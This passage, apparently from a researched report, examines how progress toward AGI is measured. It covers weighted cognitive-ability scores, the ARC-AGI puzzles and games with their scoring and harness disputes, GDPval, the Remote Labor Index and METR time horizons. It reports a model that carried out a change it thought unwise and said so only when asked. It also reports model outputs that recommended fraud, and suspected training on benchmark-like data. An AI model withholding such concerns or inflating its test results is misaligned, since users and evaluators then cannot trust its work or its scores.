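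With these weights GPT-5's score rises from 58 to 65. This is odd because Reynolds was worried that a system without memory storage gets too much credit. His example lowers storage's weight from 10 per cent to 7, so GPT-5 loses fewer points for lacking it. He presents the weights as provisional and would revise them after experiments that weaken one ability in an AI system and measure the effect on the others.

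Researchers can disagree widely about how to weight the abilities in such a score. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC theory but gives half the total weight to sensing and movement, so a system that reasoned perfectly but had no body would score 50 per cent.

Reynolds also objects to testing most abilities only once. If a model scores 70 per cent on reasoning today and 30 per cent tomorrow, the higher score describes it poorly. He proposes retesting after delays and other disruptions, and measuring how well the new profile correlates with the old. This would detect a change in the model's relative strengths but not a uniform decline, because the correlation would still be perfect if all ten scores halved.

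### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

As with Davis's example of a written driving exam, a good score on an intelligence test may show less about a machine than the same score would about a person. Two groups' scores are comparable only if the test measures the same thing in both, a property called measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) discusses this property and uses a personality test to show how it can fail.

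*GYROval* (2026) reports an example from questionnaires, which often include opposite statements such as "I am outgoing" and "I am shy". People's scores on the two kinds of statement were negatively correlated, as expected, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. In language models the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, so models that agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite.

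Tests of ability are less vulnerable to this problem, because 60,003 minus 46,789 has the same answer for everyone, but it is uncertain what else a correct answer indicates. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat Raven's puzzles as a direct measure of abstract induction, not as a proxy for overall intelligence, and test the other abilities separately. To guard against memorized answers, they advise graders to rephrase questions or use similar ones. They also cite research showing that many AI capabilities increase with the amount of computing power used in training. This suggests that abilities tend to be correlated in machines too, but not that they fall into the same ten groups.

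Researchers even dispute whether a single general factor explains why people do well across different tests. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes one doubter, Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. If he is right, this weakens Reynolds's weights, which rely on that factor, more than the equal-weight score, which only requires the ten abilities to be worth measuring.

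The ten domains may also omit the ability to point out problems without being asked. The forum post *a bad definition of agi* describes a model that made a change the user requested, then said the change was certainly not a good idea when the user asked about it afterwards. The post compares this to a hairdresser who gives customers exactly the haircut they request and then tells them it looks awful. A test would probably miss this weakness, since the model gave a sensible opinion once asked. Aguilera Briones also notes that the definition doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

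### No scores for 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a score on this scale for any model released in 2026. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used scores from the original table. The 57 per cent figure therefore describes a 2025 model, not current AI. Fourati calculated coherence scores for some later models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but from 17 other benchmarks, so they are not comparable with scores on this scale.

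One reason may be that grading takes a lot of work. A grader has to show the system whole films, wait through the delays in the memory tests and mark many answers by hand. The Raven's puzzles that Hendrycks and colleagues used are also private. Anyone may substitute other tests and publish an estimate, but two graders could then reach different totals for the same model. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 per cent was unlikely within the next year. More than a year after the paper first appeared, no one has published a score that could be used to check that forecast.

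## The ARC-AGI puzzles as a measure of the distance to AGI

ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, tests how efficiently a system learns something new, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues' score adds up what a system can already do. ARC-AGI's organizers have published results for models released as recently as November 2026.

The AI researcher François Chollet released the first puzzles alongside *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), in which he defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". A system's skill at a task depends partly on what it knew beforehand and how much it practised, so skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence. Chollet's definition judges skill relative to that knowledge and practice, and to how much the new tasks differ from the practised ones. If two people who have never driven anything learn to drive equally well, one after 20 lessons and the other after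 100, the first has shown more intelligence by this definition.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now runs the series. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines an AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can learn, as efficiently as they do. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

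### A puzzle from the first version

Each puzzle in the first version gives two or more examples of a grid before and after some change. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The table shows an invented puzzle in this format. Numbers represent the colours, as they do when language models receive the puzzles, and 0 is the background.

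| | Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | Test, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 3 0 0 | 5 5 0 0 | 2 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 4 4 |
| Row 2 | 3 0 0 0 | 5 0 0 0 | 0 0 7 0 | 0 0 2 0 | 0 0 4 4 |
| Row 3 | 0 0 0 5 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 7 7 7 | 0 2 2 2 | 8 0 0 0 |

In the first example, a shape of 3s turns into 5s and the loose 5 disappears. The rule might be that every shape turns into 5s, or that the shape takes the colour of the loose cell. The second example rules out the first idea, because the shape turns into 2s, the colour of that grid's loose cell. In the test grid, the square of 4s should therefore become a square of 8s, and the loose 8 should disappear. The test taker has two attempts.

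According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the puzzles assume only what children usually know by the age of four, such as that objects persist and can be counted. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to earlier ones should not help.

### How AI systems beat the first two versions

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse for years. Chollet, whom Willison (2024) quotes, noted that their scores had gone from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent within the benchmark's cost limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, but Chollet still said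 it could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not.

ARC Prize announced the second version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It kept the format but combined several rules in one puzzle, and people took about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. OpenAI's o3, on a medium setting, scored 3 per cent, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. By November 2026 the best model scored 95.8 per cent.

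Some of that progress may have come from training on ARC puzzles or similar ones. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the second version, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are the colours that ARC puzzles assign to those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training. A developer could also have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers, and train on the reasoning that succeeded. The researchers could not tell whether any developer had done this deliberately, or how much it had helped.

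Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorizing them, but developers can still train it on very similar puzzles. By Chollet's definition, this training raises the model's skill without showing that it learns efficiently.

### A game from the third version

ARC Prize launched the third version of ARC-AGI on 25 March 2026, replacing the static grid puzzles with 135 small video games. Of these, 25 are public, 55 are kept private to test commercial models, and another 55 are kept private for ARC Prize's competition. ARC Prize tried to make the private games different from the public ones so that practice on the public games would help little.

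A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few unlabelled keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game called cd82, which a player might solve as follows:

1. Pressing keys to see what changes, the player finds that one rotates a container and another dips it in paint.
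2. The player notices a pattern in the top left corner and guesses that the aim is to copy it.
3. The player combines these discoveries by turning the container the right way round and then dipping it.
4. The first level ends, and the player uses the same rules in five harder ones.

Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished it, though two never got past the second level. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found the rotation by its fourth move and the paint by its sixth, but never combined them into a plan, and scored zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 misidentified the game as other familiar games, including one in which players flood a board with colour.

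A model could win a level without understanding the game. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game, ka59, in 37 moves on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, and the model never recovered.

### The human study and the scoring formula

To set a human baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games at a test centre in San Francisco. It paid them between $115 and $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it on their first attempt.

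When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that each game can be solved by some people. A typical player did much less well. The figures for the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 finished games in 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. Only two of the 14 people who tried the hardest game finished it.

The scoring formula compares numbers of moves. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how many moves they took, and uses the median as the baseline, *h*. If the number of people is even, it takes the slower of the middle two. An AI that completes the level in *a* moves gets

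level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Suppose five people complete a level in 18, 22, 30, 41 and 75 moves, so the baseline is 30. An AI that takes 40 moves scores (30/40)², or 56 per cent. With 60 moves it scores 25 per cent, and with 20 it gets the maximum of 115 per cent. Only moves that affect the game count, so thinking does not lower the score.

Later levels count for more. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, so the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. An AI that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves on the next two and fails the last would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 5) / 21, or 39 per cent. The total score is the average over all games, and no game can score more than 100 per cent.

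At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. A model that completed only the first level, the tutorial, of every six-level game at the human pace would have scored 4.8 per cent, so the leading models were usually failing even the tutorial level.

*momom2's Shortform* objects that the contrast between 100 per cent for humans and less than 1 per cent for AI comes from the metric. People who fail a level don't affect its baseline, while the squared formula penalises an AI for being slightly slow. The objection to these headline figures is fair. A better comparison for the launch scores is 48 per cent, OpenAI's estimate in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) of what the average tester would have scored on the public games. Even by that standard, the models were far behind people in March.

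### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

ARC Prize at first refused to report scores from specially built harnesses, the software around a model, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than the designers'. It had seen how much a harness could depend on the games its designers knew. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0 on another.

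In July 2026 OpenAI showed that the official harness could also hold a model back. It discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the model could see about 40 frames at most.

OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much output. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that Chollet accepted such settings as fair as long as the developer had not made them for the benchmark and offered them to all customers.

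When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 2 September 2026, ARC Prize therefore published results from two harnesses. Its standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the private games for commercial models, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the standard harness.

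Both numbers are right because they measure different things. The standard harness measures how well a model plays when all it keeps from one move to the next is the notes it chose to write. Every model is tested under the same conditions, so this number is better for comparing companies. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model plays with the memory available to customers. This is also closer to the human study, in which people remembered their thinking from one move to the next. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

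Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* put Astra's 99.9 per cent next to 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and only a footnote explained that OpenAI had run Astra with different settings. TNW, in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7 per cent for Astra against 7.8 per cent for Sol.

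TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. With the same two memory features, Sol reached only 38.3 per cent on the public games, so most of the remaining improvement must have come from the model. The two sets of games differ, but easier games are unlikely to explain Astra's result, because Sol did worse on the private games than on the public ones in the official harness.

Astra also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels when run in the Provider Adapter at its highest effort setting, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median for people who completed the level, so it excludes those who failed. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even in games it could solve.

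People are still more efficient by other measures. Astra's best run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempt, before bonuses. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a player's brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

### Other models by November 2026

Astra did not keep its lead for long. The table gives a selection of scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, as of 20 November 2026.

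| Model | Developer | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | DeepSeek | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

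The list doesn't specify the harness used for each score. Its 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 Astra matches the Provider Adapter result, so none of the list's scores should be compared with Astra's 62.7 per cent.

The strongest models have saturated all three versions, meaning that their scores are too close to the maximum to tell them apart. The third version still separates weaker models. Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are almost level on the first two versions but 70 points apart on the third. Differences between harnesses might explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. The games in the third version seem to require something that the still puzzles in the first two do not, such as exploring or keeping track of what one has learned.

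### What a full score measures

The formula counts a player's moves within a game but not what the player learned beforehand. Chollet's definition requires allowing for prior experience, but nobody outside the companies knows how many similar games their models practised on. In July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent, about four times the previous record. The Decoder noted in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* that Anthropic had not explained the jump, and it considered targeted training a plausible cause. Astra learned each game in fewer moves than people did, but this doesn't show that it needed as little experience overall as they did.

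The games may test perception as well as learning. People see a coloured picture, while models receive the grid as text, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores depend more on perception than on planning. ARC Prize's best reply is that Opus 4.6, using the Duke harness, almost mastered one game from the same text. This shows that perception was not the obstacle in that game, though the model still scored zero in the other.

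Aguilera Briones worries more broadly that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. ARC Prize partly concedes this when it describes the games as having fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. A system could master all 135 games and still be unable to learn other skills that people acquire, such as calming an angry customer.

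### Moving the goalposts, or measuring what is left

When ARC Prize released its human data in April 2026, it wrote that "We do not yet have AGI" and presented the data as proof. Five months later a model matched the human baseline, and OpenAI declared the same day that an AGI era had begun. ARC Prize did not call the model AGI, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". To a sceptic, the organizers seem to keep changing the standard, because they cite a gap between people and machines as proof that AGI has not arrived, then look for another gap when that one closes.

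ARC Prize says the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, which changes as AI improves. When it launched the third version, it also said that saturating that version would not be "proof of achieving AGI". In December 2024, before the second version existed, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI.

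ARC Prize was justified in treating a low score as evidence against AGI without treating a high score as proof of it. If AGI means being able to learn any skill a human can, a single game that people can learn and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not AGI. Solving many games does not prove that it is, because it might still fail the next one. The definition has also stayed much the same since 2019, although the tests have changed.

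The claim that each version measures what remains of a shrinking gap between people and AI is weaker, because the tests have become harder for people too. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, cites a study in which online workers averaged 64 per cent on the first version's public evaluation puzzles. The post calculates that people averaged at most about 53 per cent on the second version's puzzles for testing commercial models. In the third version's public games, people finished 42 per cent of their attempts. These figures come from different groups and scoring methods, so the size of the decline means little. But games that people fail to finish in most attempts are not easy for regular people, and an AI's failure at them is weaker evidence that it lacks an ordinary human ability.

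The next version could move further from Chollet's stopping point. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving themselves). Most people could not do well at either, so failing a benchmark built around them would not show that AI was below human level.

The scores are also a poor guide to how far away AGI is in time. The leading score on the third version went from 0.5 per cent to 99.9 per cent in 161 days, although part of that rise came from the change of harness. Chollet had predicted in February that saturation would take about a year. A score near zero can mean that models lack one ability that all the games require, and the score can rise almost to the maximum as soon as a developer supplies it.

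## Measuring AI on paid work: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and task length

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work", and three benchmarks from 2025 come closer to testing that than ARC-AGI's puzzles do. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on single assignments from office jobs, while the Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance projects. The time horizon, from the non-profit evaluator METR, measures how long a task an AI can complete, mostly in software. The three can give very different impressions of the same model.

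### GDPval: one assignment, two unlabelled files

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. Within each sector, it selects the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mainly on a computer. An occupation qualified if an OpenAI model classified at least 60 per cent of its tasks as digital, with each task weighted by its importance to the job. The 44 occupations include lawyers, software developers, registered nurses and concierges, and their workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

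People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, and its main results come from these.

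Other experts in the same occupation grade the work. They read the request and rank two or more unlabelled products, one of them by a professional, which takes over an hour per comparison. Style can still reveal who made a product, since OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts who graded the same product agreed about 71 per cent of the time, so GDPval scores partly reflect the graders' taste.

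In the first results, experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9 per cent. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) examines this result by working through sample tasks.

GDPval leaves out manual work and anything that depends on unwritten knowledge, personal data, specialist company software or talking to people. Its prompts also specify exactly what to do. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their length, removing hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context.

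The testing firm Artificial Analysis scores newer models on its own variant of GDPval. According to its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, the firm gives models a command line and a web browser for the 220 public tasks, then converts blind comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Claude Fable 5 led in June 2026 with a rating of 1932 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The variant has since moved to a second version with its own scale, on which the software company Vellum lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 1853 and Claude Opus 5 at 1824. If a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, as is usual, Fable 5.1 would win 54 per cent of comparisons with Opus 5.

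An Elo rating only compares contestants with one another, so Fable 5.1's rating of 1853 does not show whether it does better work than an accountant. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that GDPval has no upper limit, because once models beat the professional too easily, a stronger model can become the standard instead. The ranking would still be useful, but it would no longer measure performance against the human level.

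### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) takes most of its tasks from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. The project was run jointly by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They also collected some less common kinds of work from other sources. After cleaning the data, they had 240 projects, each with a brief, input files and the professional's finished work.

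The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. One project was to make five 3D animations of earbuds with a replaceable battery. Another was to produce three designs for a bathroom and six furniture layouts for the rest of the flat, with lighting and electrical plans for the chosen layout.

Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether the AI's satisfy the brief as well as the professional's do and whether a "reasonable client" would accept them. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed 94 per cent of the time and took only 11 minutes on average, partly because many of the first models' failures were obvious. Some agents handed in corrupted files, or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.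 Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work improved, so today's models are probably harder to judge.

The table shows how the best published score has risen. The last column converts each rate into a number of projects out of 240.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
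| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, while the newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both give 16.1 per cent. The Center for AI Safety also gave the July models a better harness, which accounts for an unknown part of the rise. Anthropic published the November figure when it released Fable 5.2, and listed Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21 per cent each. The best system therefore still fails on more than half of the projects, and the index can distinguish between the leading models.

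The index excludes work that requires talking to the client, working in a team or doing anything physical. It also excludes work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's position in search engines. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories partly because AI could already do many of those projects. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to track progress, but it means the automation rate probably understates the share of the whole freelance market that AI can handle.

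The rate also gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $5,000 animation. Manus completed 2.5 per cent of the projects, but these were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent of the total value.

### METR's time horizon: how long a task?

METR doesn't compare the quality of an AI's work with a person's. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, use people to measure how hard a task is. Their method has three steps:

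1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt each task. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
2. An AI attempts each task several times, and a program usually decides whether it succeeded.
3. A curve fitted to the results relates the AI's chance of success to the length of the task.

The first set had 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person a few seconds (picking out which of four files is a shell script), and one of the longer ones takes eight hours (making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster). If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the length at which the AI succeeds half the time, the curve is

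*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the chance of success and *β* controls how quickly it falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is *h*. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which *p* is 0.8, and it is always shorter.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR measured a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. Those two points fix *β* at about 0.81 and determine the rest of the curve.

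| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

Someone who needs GPT-5 to be right four times out of five can therefore give it only jobs that take a person 25 minutes or less. The horizon measures human working time, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50 per cent chance of success is an average across tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

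In the original study, the 50 per cent horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had projected that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the newer pace, it would grow from 40 hours to 167 in another seven or eight months.

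### Where the time horizon runs out

To find the task length at which an AI fails half the time, a benchmark needs enough tasks that the AI fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even an expanded set of tasks "nearly saturated". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set.

Adding longer tasks takes many hours of human work because people have to do them. If ten people each spend 40 hours on one task, they use 400 hours, about a sixth of all the human working time recorded in the original study. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue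 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new task set includes more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, whose human completion times are estimates.

The models did badly on some of the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a horizon of a working week on tasks with checkable answers may therefore still do poorly on much shorter tasks that require judgement.

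The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

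The same proportional increase in time horizon can also reflect different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compared how long 228 tasks took humans with how hard they were for 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. It was therefore much easier for an AI to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

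### Why the measures disagree

GPT-5.2 scored 70.9 per cent on GDPval but automated only 2.5 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Its predecessor, GPT-5, scored 39 per cent on GDPval and automated 1.7 per cent of the projects. GPT-5 was therefore well behind professionals on GDPval and GPT-5.2 was well ahead of them, but the number of Remote Labor Index projects completed rose only from about four to about six.

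One reason is that a project has many parts, any of which can ruin it. Suppose GPT-5.2 had a 70.9 per cent chance of getting each part right, independently of the others. It would then complete a ten-part project 3.2 per cent of the time. Real parts aren't independent, and a win on GDPval isn't the same as getting something right, but the calculation shows how a model can be good at assignments and still almost never finish a project.

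Task length explains only some of the gap. The median project in the index takes a person 11.5 hours. METR's curve for GPT-5 gives it a 21 per cent chance of success at that length, about 12 times its actual rate on the index. The kind of work probably explains the rest. METR's tasks are mostly software, where a model can run its program to see if it works. The index includes a lot of video, 3D modelling, graphic design and architecture, and Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that could not check how their own work looked or sounded. METR also found that scores drop substantially when people judge an agent's work as a whole instead of using an automatic check.

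The index's pass mark is stricter than GDPval's about completeness but more lenient about quality. A client who ordered five animations will reject a set of four, however good they are, but may accept a plain report that does the job. On GDPval, that report loses if the professional's is better. When experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29 per cent of the losing products as bad or catastrophic, which is roughly 18 per cent of everything GPT-5 produced. If GDPval had asked only whether the work was usable, GPT-5 would have scored far above 39 per cent. The low scores on the index are therefore mainly due to the projects, not to strict clients.

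### What score would count as "most economically valuable work"?

On a simple reading of the charter's definition, a system passes when it scores over 50 per cent on a sample of paid work. GPT-5.2 passed on GDPval in 2025, but Fable 5.2, a far stronger model, still fails on the Remote Labor Index. METR's time horizon has no such threshold because it measures task length, not a share of the economy. Concluding from any of these scores that a system meets the charter's definition requires several further assumptions.

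GDPval's public set gives every occupation equal weight, with five tasks each, although general and operations managers earn a total of $477 billion a year and concierges $1.8 billion. The ten occupations with the largest wage bills account for about 64 per cent of the wages that GDPval covers. A system that lost every comparison with people in those ten and won every one in the other 34 would score 77 per cent, even though those 34 occupations earn only about 36 per cent of the wages.

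GDPval covers 44 occupations, which earn about 30 per cent of US wages if those wages total roughly $10 trillion a year. Even a perfect score would therefore not cover most work by value unless the result also held for other occupations. The result might not hold for all the work within the 44 occupations either. A model could beat registered nurses, who have the second-largest wage bill in the set, at every written assignment and still be unable to change a dressing. The public tasks touch only 208 of the 1,470 tasks that a US government database lists for these jobs, or 14 per cent.

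Physical work limits what any computer-based test can establish. If digital work accounts for a share *d* of all wages, and a system outperforms people at a share *a* of that work, it meets the definition by value only when *d* × *a* is more than 0.5. If *d* is 60 per cent, the system has to outperform people at more than 83 per cent of digital work. If *d* is 50 per cent or less, outperforming people at all digital work would not be enough, and the system would also need a robot to do physical work.

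The charter also requires systems to be "highly autonomous", and this is where supervision comes in. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what happens when a professional tries GPT-5 once, checks the result and redoes the work if it isn't good enough. The professional alone needs 404 minutes for an average task. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes, checking takes 109, and in 61 per cent of cases the professional has to do the task anyway:

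4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

A model that works 90 times faster than a person therefore reduces the total time by only 11 per cent. Even if it never lost a comparison, the total would be about 113 minutes, nearly all of it human checking, so the model would be extremely useful but hardly autonomous.

An employer could skip the checks, which would save about $360 per task. But a win rate doesn't show how bad the losses are. Experts rated around 3 per cent of GPT-5's losing products as catastrophic, or about one in every 55 of all its products, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. If each catastrophe cost more than about $20,000, the losses would exceed the savings, even before counting work that was merely bad. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and newer ones presumably do better.

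The price of running the AI matters much less. An AI attempt at a Remote Labor Index project cost $2.34 on average in 2025, compared with a median price of $200 for the professional's work. Mazeika and colleagues also report "autoflation", the percentage by which AI reduces the total cost of all the projects. If three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an AI can do only the cheapest, for $5, the total falls from $1,000 to $905. The AI has automated a third of the projects and reduced the total cost by 9.5 per cent.

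Finally, a job is more than a list of tasks. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to track real usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can take over whole digital professions. An accountant, for example, also has to notice when a client stops sending receipts, ask why, and judge whether the answer is believable.

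Much of what an experienced employee knows is also specific to the workplace. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some of METR's own software problems, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR bases its time horizons on how long such newcomers take. If the same ratio applied generally, a task that takes a contractor 40 hours would take the regular employee between 2 and 8 hours, so an AI with a horizon of a working week might replace a day or less of that employee's work.

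## Automated AI research as the milestone at OpenAI and Anthropic

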